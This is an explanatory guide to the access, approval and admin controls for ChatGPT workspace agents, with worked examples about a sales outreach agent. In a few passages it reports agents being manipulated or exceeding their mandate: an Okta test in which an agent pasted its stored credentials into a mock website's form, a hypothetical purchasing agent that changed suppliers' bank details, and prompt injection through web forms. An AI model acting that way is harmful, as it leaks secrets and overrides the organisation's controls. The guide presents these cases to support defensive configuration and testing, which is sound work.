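# Human approval and admin controls for ChatGPT workspace agents

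## What workspace agents are and who controls them

Workspace agents are shared AI agents in ChatGPT that carry out multi-step tasks in an organisation's systems, such as its email, file stores, calendars and customer database. OpenAI launched them on 22 April 2026 for organisations that run ChatGPT as a managed workspace, a set of accounts whose rules the organisation sets. One employee builds an agent, and colleagues can then start it from ChatGPT or Slack. It can also run on a schedule with nobody present.

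A chatbot's mistake appears on a screen, where the reader may catch it, but an agent with access to a mailbox can send the same mistake to a customer. OpenAI therefore lets organisations limit who may build agents and what the agents can reach, require a person's approval before certain actions, and inspect logs afterwards. Several people hold these controls. An admin sets rules for the whole workspace and can take an email app away from every agent, but the employee who builds an agent chooses whether it asks anyone before it sends a message.

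### The parts of an agent

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), calls the agents "an evolution of GPTs", the customised versions of ChatGPT that many teams already used. The main difference is that workspace agents run on Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent, which gives them a place in the cloud to store files, run code and continue a long task after the person who started it has logged off.

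Building a workspace agent takes no programming. The builder describes the job in ordinary language, ChatGPT drafts a plan, and the builder corrects the plan and tries the agent on a sample request before creating it. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, describes the agent's parts. The builder writes instructions for what the agent should do and how, and picks the AI model and how much reasoning effort it uses. Apps connect the agent to outside services such as Google Drive, SharePoint or Slack, and other tools add web search and image generation. Files supply reference material, up to 512 megabytes each and 10 gigabytes in total. A skill is a reusable set of instructions for one procedure, such as scoring a sales enquiry.

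A shared agent can remember information from one run to the next, but it keeps a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT and each channel in Slack, and does not combine them, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). OpenAI advertised at launch that agents "get better as teams use them". But because the memories are separate, a correction that one salesperson makes in ChatGPT should not affect a colleague's runs unless someone also edits the agent's instructions.

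The last part is the trigger, which starts a run (one execution of the agent, from trigger to finish). A person can start a run by typing a request in ChatGPT or posting a message in a connected Slack channel. The builder can also schedule runs. Another program can start one through an API, an interface that lets programs send each other requests. The program first receives only a notice that the run is queued, and has to check back later for its status.

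### One run, from request to sent email

OpenAI reported that its own teams had built agents including a Lead Outreach Agent. The agent researches each new lead (a person or company that might buy something), scores it against the sales team's criteria, drafts a follow-up email and updates the customer database.

Suppose a company that receives 40 leads a day sets up such an agent and also lets it send some of the emails. Each day, the agent updates 40 database records, saves 40 drafts and sends 25 of them, leaving 15 for a salesperson to finish or delete. These invented volumes are modest for a sales team, but they add up to 105 changes in company systems every day.

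One of the 40 leads is a hospital purchasing manager who filled in a form on the company's website. A salesperson opens the agent in ChatGPT and asks it to handle the enquiry. The agent fetches the manager's record from the database, searches the web for the hospital and works out a score, all without changing anything. It then writes an email and calls the email app twice, first to save the draft and then to send it. Unless the builder has changed the default setting, the run pauses before each call until a person approves it. After approval, ChatGPT passes the request to the email service, which checks that the login in use has permission to send and then sends the message. The agent then records the contact in the database, again with approval, and the run ends.

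### Actions, permissions and logins

The database lookup in this run is a read action, which only fetches information. Saving the draft, sending the email and updating the record are write actions, because each changes something. Their consequences differ considerably. A salesperson can delete a poor draft and can usually correct a database field, but cannot take back an email the hospital has already read.

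Many apps connect through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act on an account at another without learning the account's password. When an employee connects Gmail, Google shows the permissions, called scopes, that ChatGPT requests and asks for consent. A scope that covers only reading mail does not allow sending it.

Consenting to an OAuth scope does not by itself enable an action in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* treats the provider's approval, the OAuth scopes and ChatGPT's own action settings as separate checks. For the outreach agent to send its email, the workspace must allow the send action, the connection must have the sending scope, and the account must have the right to send from that mailbox. Likewise, an admin who changes the policy for new actions in ChatGPT does not withdraw consent the organisation has given to Google or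 Microsoft.

The agent can use the account of whoever is running it, or one shared login for everybody. For a shared login, OpenAI recommends a service account where possible, which is an account that an organisation creates for software and that no employee uses as their own. The outreach agent might have one that can send from a single sales address and edit only the lead records. If the builder connected a personal mailbox instead, colleagues who used the agent could read or send mail as the builder.

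A builder can use a custom MCP server to reach company systems that have no ready-made app, such as an in-house price list. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a common format for offering data and actions to an AI model, and the server is the program that offers them. OpenAI does not verify custom apps built this way and advises organisations to add one only if they know and trust what is behind it, so the organisation is responsible for checking the server's code and operator.

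### Who decides what

The table sets out the division of powers that OpenAI described in its documentation between April and November 2026.

| Role | Decides | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Admin | Whether members may use, build and publish agents; which apps and app actions the workspace allows | The approval settings for ordinary ChatGPT conversations do not govern workspace agents |
| Builder | The agent's instructions, model, apps, triggers and approval rules; who may chat with it or edit it | Can use only what admins and the connected services allow |
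| Editor | Changes to instructions, files and supported apps; when to publish a new version | Cannot delete the agent, appoint other editors or set up channels and custom MCP servers |
| End user | When to start a run, what to ask for, and whether to approve an action when the agent asks | Can view the agent's instructions and tools but not change them |
| Administrator of the connected service | Which permissions the service grants to ChatGPT and what each account can reach | Does not write the agent's instructions or its approval rules |

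OpenAI uses "owner" for two of these people. A workspace owner has an admin's powers and more. An agent's owner is normally the employee who built it, and may have no authority over anything else in the workspace.

An editor of the outreach agent can rewrite its instructions and publish the new version to everyone who uses it, and OpenAI describes no step at which the builder must agree first. Editors can also configure supported apps, which probably includes setting their approval rules, although OpenAI does not say so explicitly. The builder can republish an earlier version, but the agent may already have run on the new one. However, while an agent is live in a Slack channel, only its owner can add or update its apps.

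The administrator of the connected service is easy to forget because they may never open ChatGPT, but some actions depend on their approval. For example, some actions in Outlook and Teams need permissions that only an administrator of Microsoft Entra, the system in which organisations manage their Microsoft accounts, can grant for the whole organisation. The Entra administrator must accept or cancel the entire request, because the confirmation screen doesn't let them choose individual permissions. Any permissions to be left out must be removed beforehand in ChatGPT, by turning off optional ones or disabling the actions that need the required ones. OpenAI notes that the ChatGPT and Entra administrators may be different people and tells them to coordinate.

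### What OpenAI promised at launch

OpenAI told customers in April that they would "stay in control" when they delegated work to an agent. They would decide which tools and data the agent could use, what it could do and when it needed approval. They could require it to ask before taking sensitive steps, such as editing a spreadsheet, sending an email or adding a calendar event.

The "you" in these sentences is ambiguous, and a security chief might take it to mean the organisation. In its security overview, dated one week after launch, OpenAI specified that write actions require human approval by default and that the agent's author can configure this behaviour. How long an agent keeps that cautious default therefore depends largely on its author.

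OpenAI said that admins on its Enterprise and Edu plans could control which tools and actions each group of users could access, and who could use, build and share agents. Admins could suspend an agent, and could track every agent's configuration, changes and runs through the Compliance API, part of the service OpenAI uses to export workspace records for audit. OpenAI also said that built-in safeguards help agents follow their instructions when they encounter misleading outside content, including prompt injection (text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction). It gave no figure for how often the safeguards work.

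At launch, OpenAI promised that admins would later be able to view every agent in the organisation, with its usage and connected data sources. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) date this view, in the new Agents area of the admin console, to 6 May, two weeks after launch.

### From preview to December 2026

The April release was a research preview on the Business, Enterprise, Edu and Teachers plans. Enterprise customers had to switch it on. OpenAI originally planned to start charging on 6 May. On 22 May, it made the agents generally available on Business, Enterprise and Edu, and extended the free period to 6 July. Since then, Enterprise workspaces have paid for runs in credits, at a rate that depends on how much text the model takes in and produces, so an agent that answers every message in a busy Slack channel costs more than one that runs only on Fridays.

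OpenAI has changed its plans for custom GPTs since it launched workspace agents. At launch, it said it would soon make it easy to convert custom GPTs into workspace agents. A week later, it said in the security overview that it was "exploring options" for doing so. On 11 September, it announced that it would retire custom GPTs and move them to plugins instead, which are installable packages of instructions and app connections. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, affected Enterprise workspaces lost the ability to create new GPTs on 26 October, and the standard retirement date is 11 December 2026. Workspaces with an approved deferral, and those under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, have until 11 February 2027.

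OpenAI has released other products that do some of the same work. ChatGPT Work, introduced on 9 July, is an agent that an individual directs on longer tasks, with scheduled runs and approval of important actions. Team tasks, added for Enterprise on 29 September, are the most similar to workspace agents. They let colleagues jointly maintain a recurring job that runs on a schedule or a trigger and uses company tools. Workspace administrators set up the app connections for team tasks, and a team owner then enables them for the team, whereas the builder of a workspace agent can supply the connection.

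Personal "dots", agents that belong to one person and keep working between conversations, arrived on the same day. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that each dot works on a separate cloud computer with a browser, and that OpenAI's plugins give it access to over 4,000 apps. According to an OpenAI notice of 4 November, preserved in Releasebot's *ChatGPT Enterprise/EDU Updates & Release Notes* (2026), workspace owners and admins can decide who may use dots, see the dots' connections and pause them. By 2 December, dots were on by default for Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. An Enterprise admin who never enabled workspace agents may therefore already have dots to govern.

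On 22 November 2026, the help page for workspace agents still described them as a current product and carried no retirement notice. Since launch, OpenAI has added shared editing and sharing with whole groups. However, the release notes between the July price change and 26 October contain no news of workspace agents by name, while they regularly report changes to neighbouring products. OpenAI has not said whether it will keep workspace agents and team tasks side by side or merge them. It announced the retirement of custom GPTs three months before the standard retirement date, which gives some idea of the notice to expect if it retires workspace agents. A company that depends on an outreach agent would do well to keep its own record of the agent's instructions, connections and approval rules, so that it could rebuild the agent elsewhere in that time.

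## Deciding who may use, build and publish agents

Before anyone can run an outreach agent, the organisation has to decide which employees get access to workspace agents. The larger plans use role-based access control for this. A workspace owner attaches permissions to a role, such as "sales" or "agent pilot", and assigns the role to individual people or groups. Four of these permissions concern agents, and a separate setting covers Slack.

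### The permissions one by one

The basic permission, which OpenAI calls "Enable agents", lets a member browse and run the agents available to them. A salesperson who just wants the outreach agent to handle enquiries needs only this permission.

The agent building permission lets a member create, edit and duplicate agents. A company might let its whole sales staff run agents but limit building to two or three people who know the sales process and will be responsible for the results.

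The agent publishing permission lets a member list an agent in the workspace directory, where colleagues can find it without an invitation. According to OpenAI, Enterprise and Edu admins have been able to set this permission for each role since 28 May 2026.

Another permission lets people publish agents with agent-owned connections, OpenAI's term for shared logins. This includes logins that use the builder's personal account, so OpenAI advises admins to give the permission only to people who understand the risk.

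The Slack setting is elsewhere, in the workspace's app directory, where an admin enables an app called Workspace Agents in Slack for the roles that need it. Builders may also need permissions from the company's Slack administrator.

### Defaults and differences between plans

| | Business | Enterprise | Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at launch in April 2026 | On | Off | Off |
| Custom roles | Not listed as available | Yes | Yes |
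| Managers who can edit their group's roles | No | Yes, if a workspace owner allows it | No |
| Who can invite new members | Owners, admins and ordinary members | Owners and admins | Owners and admins |

OpenAI's documentation is inconsistent about whether Business workspaces have role-based controls. The help page for workspace agents covers both Business and Enterprise, and says admins can update these controls. But OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* lists only Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers as plans with custom roles. OpenAI's release notes for Business customers, *ChatGPT Business* (2026), include most of the agent improvements of 28 May but not the role-based publishing permissions. A Business admin can probably turn agent features on or off for everyone, but probably can't let some teams publish agents and not others. OpenAI's *ChatGPT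 Business overview* directs customers who want more advanced controls to Enterprise.

Business workspaces are also easier to join. Any member can invite new people, and a workspace owner cannot prevent it, according to OpenAI's *Managing members, seat types, and roles in ChatGPT Business*. Suppose a builder opens the outreach agent to everyone in the company who has the link. If a colleague invites a freelance designer to the workspace and a paid seat is free, the designer counts as a member and can open the agent with that link. Admins can cancel a pending invitation or remove the designer later, but only if they notice the invitation or the new member.

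On Enterprise and Edu, only workspace owners can create or assign custom roles. But admins can manage groups, according to OpenAI's *Managing members, workspace roles, and seats in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, and a person who joins a group receives its roles. So an admin who can't assign the pilot role can still give it to someone by adding them to the pilot group.

Since September 2026, Enterprise workspace owners have also been able to let group managers, who may be ordinary employees, edit some settings in their group's roles. If several groups share a role, a manager's edit changes it for all of them. OpenAI has not specified whether managers can edit agent permissions, so an owner should check before delegating.

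### How roles combine

On 13 August 2026, OpenAI introduced three settings for eligible permissions in a custom role. "Default" follows the workspace setting, "On" grants the permission, and "Off" denies it through that role only. Many employees have more than one role, and they have the permission if any of those roles grants it, even if another is set to "Off".

A salesperson who joins a trial of agents might have a sales role with publishing set to Off and a pilot role with it set to On. That person can publish, because Off in the sales role doesn't block sales staff who are also in the pilot. To stop this one person, a workspace owner has to take away the pilot role, or an admin has to remove the person from the group that gives them that role. Turning publishing off in the pilot role would stop everyone in the trial who has no other role that grants it. Changes can take up to five minutes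 to apply.

A role unrelated to agents can have the same effect. Suppose the salesperson also belongs to a group whose role only gives access to a document store, and nobody has changed that role's publishing setting. If that setting is on Default and the workspace setting is On, the salesperson can publish.

| Sales role | Other role | Workspace setting | Can the salesperson publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
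| Off | On | Off | Yes |
| Off | Default | On | Yes |
| Off | Default | Off | No |
| Off | Off | On | No |
| Off | None | On | No |

The simplest way to avoid surprises is to turn publishing off for the workspace, leave it set to Off or Default in ordinary roles, and turn it on in a single publisher role. One list then shows everyone who can publish. On its training site, OpenAI has suggested separate publisher groups for schools, including one for student support agents.

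According to the same guidance, custom roles do not inherit workspace settings, and each role should contain a full set of permissions. The Default setting has since made that advice outdated for eligible permissions. An organisation that set up its roles before August should review them, because a role built with a full set of permissions may give publishing access to people who no longer need it.

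The rule almost certainly covers agents, although OpenAI's worked examples use web search. OpenAI states the rule for permissions in ordinary custom roles generally, and in its security overview it tells admins to put the permissions for using, building and publishing agents in such roles. The principle also predates August. In *RBAC Settings Recommendations for Edu* (2025), OpenAI told universities that a user gets the combined permissions of all their roles, and that "Allow" takes precedence over "Deny".

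Some agent permissions may not offer the Default setting, since some permissions have only On and Off. A workspace owner can settle both points by giving a test account two conflicting roles, waiting five minutes and trying to publish. Admins have a tool that shows which models a member can use and why, but OpenAI describes no equivalent for agents.

Lockdown Mode is the one exception to the rule. Workspace owners can assign this security configuration as a role, and it can block network-connected features even when another role allows them. OpenAI lists live web search and some app behaviour among the affected features but does not name workspace agents, so Lockdown Mode is a poor substitute for setting agent permissions correctly.

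### Sharing a particular agent

Role permissions apply across the workspace, but each agent has its own sharing settings. The agent's owner can keep it private, open it to anyone in the organisation who has the link, or publish it to the directory. The owner can also invite particular people or groups.

OpenAI describes the publishing permission only as a right to publish to the directory, so someone without it may still be able to share an agent by link. A link posted in a company-wide channel can reach as many people as a directory entry. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a workspace control for shared links, but explains it in terms of chats and scheduled tasks, so it may not cover agents. An organisation that wants to keep unreviewed agents from spreading should test link sharing from a builder's account that lacks the publishing permission. If the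 link works, limiting who can build agents is safer than limiting who can publish them.

There are three levels of access to an agent:

- **Can chat** lets a person use the agent and read its configuration, including its instructions. If the outreach agent's instructions give the largest discount it may offer, everyone with this access can read the figure.
- **Can edit** also lets a person change the shared draft, publish new versions and invite colleagues to chat with the agent.
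- **Owner** adds control over editors, directory visibility and deletion.

"Publish" can mean listing an agent in the directory or releasing a new version of one already listed. Only an agent's owner can list it, and the owner needs the publishing permission. Releasing a new version requires Can edit, and OpenAI mentions no further check against the editor's role. A salesperson whose roles all deny publishing might therefore still be able to change what an agent does for the whole company if its owner has made them an editor.

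Editors also share one draft. Suppose one editor saves a half-finished change that loosens the outreach agent's rules on whom it may contact. If another editor then corrects a spelling mistake and publishes, the new version will presumably contain both changes, although the second editor meant to release only the correction. ChatGPT warns editors when their saves conflict, but that warning is for protecting unsaved work, not for reviewing what gets published. Editors need to agree who publishes, and that person should read the whole draft first.

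### Access through groups

An agent's owner can give a whole group Can chat or Can edit access, which then follows the group's membership. This saves work when people join or leave, but the owner no longer decides who can edit the agent. If the sales group has Can edit access, a new salesperson can rewrite the outreach agent as soon as they join the group.

According to OpenAI, employees cannot ask to join a group; an owner or admin has to add them. But many organisations copy groups from their central staff directory through SCIM, a standard for syncing user records between systems. In that case, someone who updates an employee's job title or department may change who can edit an agent without knowing the agent exists.

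Leaving a group does not always end a person's access to an agent, because the highest level they have from any source applies. Suppose the agent's owner invited a salesperson individually as an editor during the trial, and later gave the sales group "Can chat" access. If the salesperson moves to finance and leaves the group, they can still edit the agent until the owner removes the individual invitation in the Share menu, which lists both people and groups.

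Workspace owners can hide the lists of members and groups from ordinary employees. This protects privacy, but a builder who cannot search for colleagues cannot invite them by name, and may share the agent by link instead. An organisation that hides these lists should give agent owners a role with access to them.

### Review before publication

OpenAI describes no setting that requires an admin to approve an agent before it is published. A builder with the right permission can publish directly. Workspace owners can inspect the agent afterwards in the admin console, and admins can unpublish or delete it, but colleagues may already have used it. For agents that can change outside systems, OpenAI tells admins to define their own expectations for review and approval "before broad rollout".

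An organisation can get close to a compulsory sign-off by combining existing controls. It gives publishing permission only to a small group of reviewers. A builder creates the outreach agent privately and invites a reviewer to inspect it. Because only an agent's owner can list it in the directory, the builder then transfers ownership to the reviewer, who publishes it. The builder keeps "Can chat" access and works on future changes in a duplicate. If the builder kept "Can edit" access, the next version could go out without review.

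This arrangement gives the reviewer more work. Some app accounts and skills stay tied to an agent's owner, so the reviewer has to reconnect and test them after the transfer. The reviewer also becomes responsible for every later update. The arrangement doesn't restrict link sharing, if builders turn out to have that option. The extra work is justified for an agent that sends 25 emails a day to potential customers, but a written rule and an occasional check are probably enough for one that only summarises public news.

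Whichever route an organisation chooses, the reviewer should be someone other than the builder and should record the answers to these questions before release:

1. Who owns the agent, and who will take over if that person leaves?
2. What is it for, and which systems can it read or change?
3. Whose account does it use in each system?
4. Which actions can it take without asking anyone, and why?
5. How did it handle a normal lead, a lead with missing details, and a web form containing text that tries to give it orders?
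6. Who can use it, who can edit it, and which groups give them that access?
7. Do its instructions contain anything that its users should not read?
8. Which version did the reviewer test, and which later changes need a new review?
9. Who can take it out of service on a day when its owner is away?

The eighth question matters most after launch, because colleagues can infer little about a new version from the approval of the previous one. An agent needs a second review if it gets a new app, a new login, a looser approval rule or a wider audience, but not if someone only corrects a typo.

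Permissions tend to widen as trials end and people change jobs, so a workspace owner should review them every few months. Warning signs include a publisher group much larger than the number of people who have published anything, and a role created for another purpose that also grants building or publishing. The review should also check each agent's Share menu for whole departments with Can edit and individual invitations left over from the trial. An agent whose owner has moved to another job should get a new owner or be removed from the directory, because there may be nobody checking what its editors publish.

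## Choosing whose account the agent acts through

When a builder connects an app to an agent, they choose between an end-user connection, which uses the account of whoever runs the agent, and an agent-owned connection, which uses a shared login. Some versions of the building interface show this choice as a switch called "Use for everyone".

Each app has its own setting, so one agent can use both kinds of account. OpenAI's *Building workspace agents in ChatGPT to complete repeatable, end-to-end work* (2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares briefs for sales meetings. It reads calendars and sends emails through each salesperson's Google account, but it reads customer documents and saves the briefs through a service account for the whole sales team.

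### How the two connections work

Suppose a salesperson asks the outreach agent to update the hospital's record in the customer database. With an end-user connection, the salesperson must first connect their own database account. The database applies that person's permissions, and its history normally shows the edit under their name. With an agent-owned connection, the builder logs in once while setting up the agent, and the salesperson does not log in. The database applies the shared account's permissions and records the edit under that account's name.

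| | End-user connection | Agent-owned, with a service account | Agent-owned, with the builder's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who logs in | Each person who runs the agent | The builder, once | The builder, once |
| Whose permissions apply | Those of the person running it | The service account's | The builder's |
| Whose name the outside service records | The person running it | The service account | The builder |
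| If the builder leaves the company | Colleagues' logins should keep working | The login should keep working if someone else looks after the account | The login probably fails when the company closes the builder's account |

The last row is partly inference. According to OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*, a removed member loses access to the workspace immediately, and their projects and GPTs pass to a workspace owner. OpenAI gives no such rule there for workspace agents or their logins.

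Companies often keep a former employee's mailbox open for a few weeks to catch late replies, and an agent connected to it might go on sending email in that person's name. This is harder to notice than a failed login. Before a builder's last day, someone should take over the agent, reconnect its apps and run it once.

### The confused deputy problem

A confused deputy is a program with wide permissions that uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. This can happen even when the person asking is not an attacker and every login is valid.

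Suppose the customer database holds 4,000 records. The sales manager can open all of them, and each salesperson can open the 200 in their own territory. The manager builds the outreach agent, gives it an agent-owned connection to the database using the manager's login, and shares the agent with the team. A salesperson asks the agent which hospitals have contracts ending this quarter. The agent searches all 4,000 records and lists hospitals in other people's territories. Through the agent, the salesperson can now reach 3,800 records that they can't open directly.

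Approval requests would not prevent this, because by default they cover write actions and a search is a read action. They offer limited protection for edits too, because the agent asks the person running it for approval. A salesperson could therefore approve a change to a record they have no right to edit.

The manager could instruct the agent to show each person only their own customers' records, but the database would still return the others if the agent searched for them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and recommends enforcing limits close to the affected system.

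Switching to an end-user connection solves the problem for the salesperson, because the agent now searches only the 200 records that the salesperson can access. But when the manager runs the agent, it can still reach all 4,000, far more than it needs to answer one enquiry. An end-user connection stops the agent from exceeding its user's access, but that access may be very wide.

A service account can have narrower access than either. Suppose the database administrator creates one that can open only the 600 records marked as open leads. The agent can then reach those records but none of the existing customers' contracts, whoever runs it. A salesperson could still see leads from other territories. If that matters to the company, it should narrow the account further or share the agent only with people who are allowed to see all 600.

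### OpenAI's warnings about personal accounts

If an agent uses its builder's personal login, colleagues may be able to act "as the creator", in OpenAI's words. OpenAI recommends service accounts. It also advises builders to give the agent only the access its job requires (least privilege), limit its audience, avoid sensitive or high-impact apps, and audit agent configurations regularly. For Slack, where every app must use a shared connection, OpenAI says builders should always use a service account.

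OpenAI describes no check that enforces this advice. Admins have one partial safeguard: OpenAI says that for apps with a "Manage domains" setting, they can list the email domains whose accounts members may connect. Listing only the company's domain keeps out a builder's private Gmail account, but not their work mailbox. An empty list allows every domain.

For the audit, someone has to open each agent and identify the account behind every shared connection. On Enterprise and Edu, logs can help by showing when someone connects or disconnects an app account. A reviewer should ask about any account that has an employee's name on it.

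### Scheduled and API-triggered runs

When a schedule or another program starts a run, there may be no one present to log in. The account the agent acts through then depends on both the trigger and the connection.

| What starts the run | With an end-user connection | With an agent-owned connection |
|---|---|---|
| A person in ChatGPT | That person's account | The shared account |
| A schedule in ChatGPT | The account of the person who created the schedule | The shared account |
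| Another program, through the API | Probably the account of the access token's owner | The shared account |
| A message in Slack | Not available | The shared account |

A schedule in ChatGPT runs as the person who created it, according to OpenAI's sales example. If the manager schedules the outreach agent for 7 a.m. and the database uses an end-user connection, that run can reach all 4,000 records. Each salesperson who wants the agent to work through their own accounts has to connect them and create their own schedule.

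The sales example is a better guide to schedules in ChatGPT than OpenAI's security overview because it is more specific. The overview says that agents generally rely on shared or builder-configured connections in Slack and on "other non-interactive surfaces". That phrase could include schedules, so the overview might seem to contradict the example. A builder should still check which account the first scheduled run used.

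An API request includes an access token, a secret string that identifies a workspace member. According to OpenAI's *Authenticate with Workspace Agent access tokens*, members can create these tokens only after an admin allows it, and each workspace agent token works only with that API. The request fails if the token's owner doesn't have permission to run the agent.

OpenAI is less clear about which app login these runs use. Its *Trigger a Workspace Agent from the API* (2026) says that with an end-user connection, the caller "may need" the right access to the app. The caller is presumably the token's owner, so when the hospital's purchasing manager fills in the web form, the run might use the account of the engineer who connected the form to the agent. OpenAI suggests a shared connection for work that needs consistent access, such as posting to a team channel or using a shared inbox. It also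 advises choosing a token owner who makes it clear where runs came from.

### When a shared connection is worth it

Unattended work is the best reason to use a shared connection. The outreach agent can process a lead that arrives at 2 a.m. without depending on any salesperson's login, and it keeps working when a salesperson changes jobs. Everyone also gets results from the same documents, whereas with end-user connections, two colleagues can get different answers to the same question because one of them cannot open a file.

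A shared connection also gives the security team one account to examine. If 30 salespeople use the agent through their own logins, what it can access depends on 30 sets of permissions, some left over from old jobs. With a single service account, an administrator can reduce the agent's permissions without affecting anyone's ordinary work.

Everyone who can run the agent can use the shared account's access. If an owner opens the agent to the whole company, the finance department can search the sales leads too. The login also stays available between runs, and if it fails, the agent fails for everyone.

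Another drawback is that the outside service no longer shows who asked for a change. If the outreach account overwrites a phone number at 10:42, the database history shows the account but not the salesperson. On Enterprise and Edu, OpenAI's logs can supply that information. According to Elastic, which makes software for searching logs, their fields include the person or trigger that started the run, the connection and the action called. An investigator can match the edit to a run, and the run to a person or a schedule.

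OpenAI keeps these logs for only 30 days, according to its *Compliance API documentation*, so a company that may need to investigate older changes has to save copies. Business workspaces do not get the logs. The analytics page counts an agent's users and runs, but those totals do not show who changed the phone number. End-user connections are therefore the better choice for a Business customer that needs a name recorded with every edit.

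It makes sense for the outreach agent to use both kinds of account. Emails that a salesperson will finish and sign belong in that salesperson's mailbox, and OpenAI reported that its own sales agent puts drafts in the rep's inbox. Processing new leads overnight calls for a service account. If the company wants both, it can duplicate the agent and give each copy its own connections, but it must maintain two sets of instructions.

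### Giving the agent its own identity

Identity specialists want each agent to have its own identity, rather than use an employee's account or a shared one, so that a company can limit the agent, trace its actions and shut it off without affecting any person. *The Agent Smith Dilemma* (Au, 2026) describes every agent a company deploys as a new "proxy identity" inside its perimeter.

OpenAI's own security guide similarly says that companies must not treat agents' identities as equivalent to employees', and that records should connect the person who requested the work to the agent, its task, its action and the result. It recommends short-lived credentials that work for one task and one system, instead of long-lived or shared ones such as passwords and API keys. An agent-owned connection in ChatGPT fits this advice poorly because it gives many people continuing access through one account, even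 if it uses OAuth and nobody shares a password.

Using a service account is not enough on its own, either. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) describes a hypothetical team in a hurry that gives a purchasing agent an existing service account with broad permissions. The agent places orders outside company policy and changes suppliers' bank details, and nobody can easily reconstruct what happened. Bradshaw recommends a named sponsor, a bounded mandate, narrow permissions, an explicit level of autonomy and a usable evidence trail. Reusing an old account is an easy mistake because creating a new one means waiting for another administrator.

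Companies that sell identity products also recommend limiting what an agent can reach, because it cannot misuse access that nobody gave it. This is the main recommendation of *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026), which describes tests by the identity company Okta on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. In one test, an agent asked to fill in a form on a mock website pasted its entire store of passwords and access keys into the email field. That agent ran on a model without the usual safeguards and could read its own credentials, so the result does not show how a ChatGPT agent would behave, but the recommendation still applies.

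SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026) reports similar proposals from an event held by SailPoint, another identity company. They include a human owner for each agent and "just-in-time" access, which a system grants only when the agent needs it. VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), an article sponsored by Cisco, adds that an agent should have a credential it cannot leak. These companies profit if customers accept the argument, but a company can narrow an agent's permissions and name an owner without buying anything.

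Some products already offer parts of this. In Runlayer, a platform for running agents, an agent has its own account, and when it works for a user it can do only what both the agent and the user are allowed to do. In the sales example, an agent limited to the 600 open leads would show a salesperson only those that are also among that person's 200 records. This rule removes the confused deputy problem, but OpenAI describes no equivalent for workspace agents.

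Outside services are also starting to label automated work. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes one field that marks the actor as an AI agent and another that identifies its session. Notion lists a bot as the actor when a program uses an admin token. A workspace agent that uses a salesperson's login may not get a label like these, so its edits can look like the salesperson's own.

The closest substitute in ChatGPT is a separate service account for each agent, named after the agent. The database history then shows which agent made a change, and an administrator can disable that account without stopping other agents.

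### Choosing and testing a connection

A builder can work through these steps for each app, with help from the administrator of the connected service:

1. List every way a run can start. If a person always starts it in ChatGPT, begin with an end-user connection.
2. If runs must work with nobody present, or in Slack, ask for a new service account for this agent alone. Name an employee to look after it.
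3. Give the account only the records and permissions the job needs. Compare its reach with that of the least privileged person who can use the agent, and narrow the account or the audience if they don't match.
4. Create a dummy customer record that the manager can open but an ordinary salesperson cannot. Ask a salesperson to search for it through the agent. If the agent finds it, decide whether everyone with access to the agent may see that kind of record.
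5. Have the salesperson change a harmless test record. Check whose name appears in the outside service and, on Enterprise or Edu, whether the logs lead back to the salesperson.
6. Trigger one scheduled run and one API run if the agent will use them. Check the result in the database or mailbox itself, and note which account did the work. Then try a token whose owner has no access to the agent, which should fail.
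7. Disconnect the builder's personal logins and ask a colleague to run the agent. If it stops working, it still depends on the builder.

The builder's own preview cannot replace the fourth step, because a manager who tests the agent with a manager's login will see 4,000 records and may find nothing wrong.

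## Limiting the apps and actions an agent can use

An agent can do only what its account allows, but most accounts allow more than the job requires. For example, a service account that can open 600 lead records may also be able to delete them. ChatGPT has further controls that can turn off entire apps or individual actions, or restrict what an agent can put in a request, such as the recipient of an email.

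### Six checks on one email

Before the outreach agent can email the hospital's purchasing manager, its request has to pass six checks.

| Check | Who sets it | What this email needs |
|---|---|---|
| Account permissions | Administrator of the email service | The account may send from the sales address |
| OAuth scopes | The same administrator, or whoever connects the account | The connection includes permission to send |
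| App access | ChatGPT admin | The email app is on, for the workspace or the right role |
| Enabled actions | ChatGPT admin | The send action is on |
| Parameter constraints | ChatGPT admin | The recipient is within the company-wide limits |
| Action constraints | The agent's builder | The recipient is within this agent's limits |

One failure stops the email, so a builder cannot restore a permission that someone else has withheld. Users tend to get an error when the settings conflict. According to OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT*, this can happen if a ChatGPT admin enables an action whose scope Google Workspace blocks. To fix this, either the Google administrator approves the scope or the ChatGPT admin turns off the action. Turning it off is better unless someone can name a task that needs it.

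Scopes are often too broad to limit an agent's access on their own. OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* lists the scope Files.ReadWrite.All, which covers every file the signed-in user can access. Microsoft has a narrower scope for selected sites, but ChatGPT's live SharePoint search does not support it. Admins can instead list the permitted sites in ChatGPT, and OpenAI enforces that list. If the list contains a mistake, Microsoft will still provide the files, so it is safer to give the account itself access to fewer sites.

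Enterprise and Edu admins can enable an app for only some roles, while Business admins can only turn it on or off for everyone. OpenAI does not document what happens when a salesperson whose role lacks the email app runs an agent with a shared mailbox. An admin can find out by running the agent from a test account with that role.

### What an admin can rule out for every agent

According to OpenAI's April security overview, admins control which apps and actions are available across the workspace, and builders work within the enabled apps. In December 2026, OpenAI told admins that the builder's settings for each agent determine which app actions that agent can use. This probably means that the builder chooses from the actions the admin has left on, although the December statement alone could also mean that the builder's choices replace the admin's.

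A company that relies on this limit should test it. An admin can turn off a harmless write action, such as creating a calendar event, and then ask an existing agent to create one. If the event appears, the company can't rely on its action list to restrict agents and will have to limit the accounts and scopes instead.

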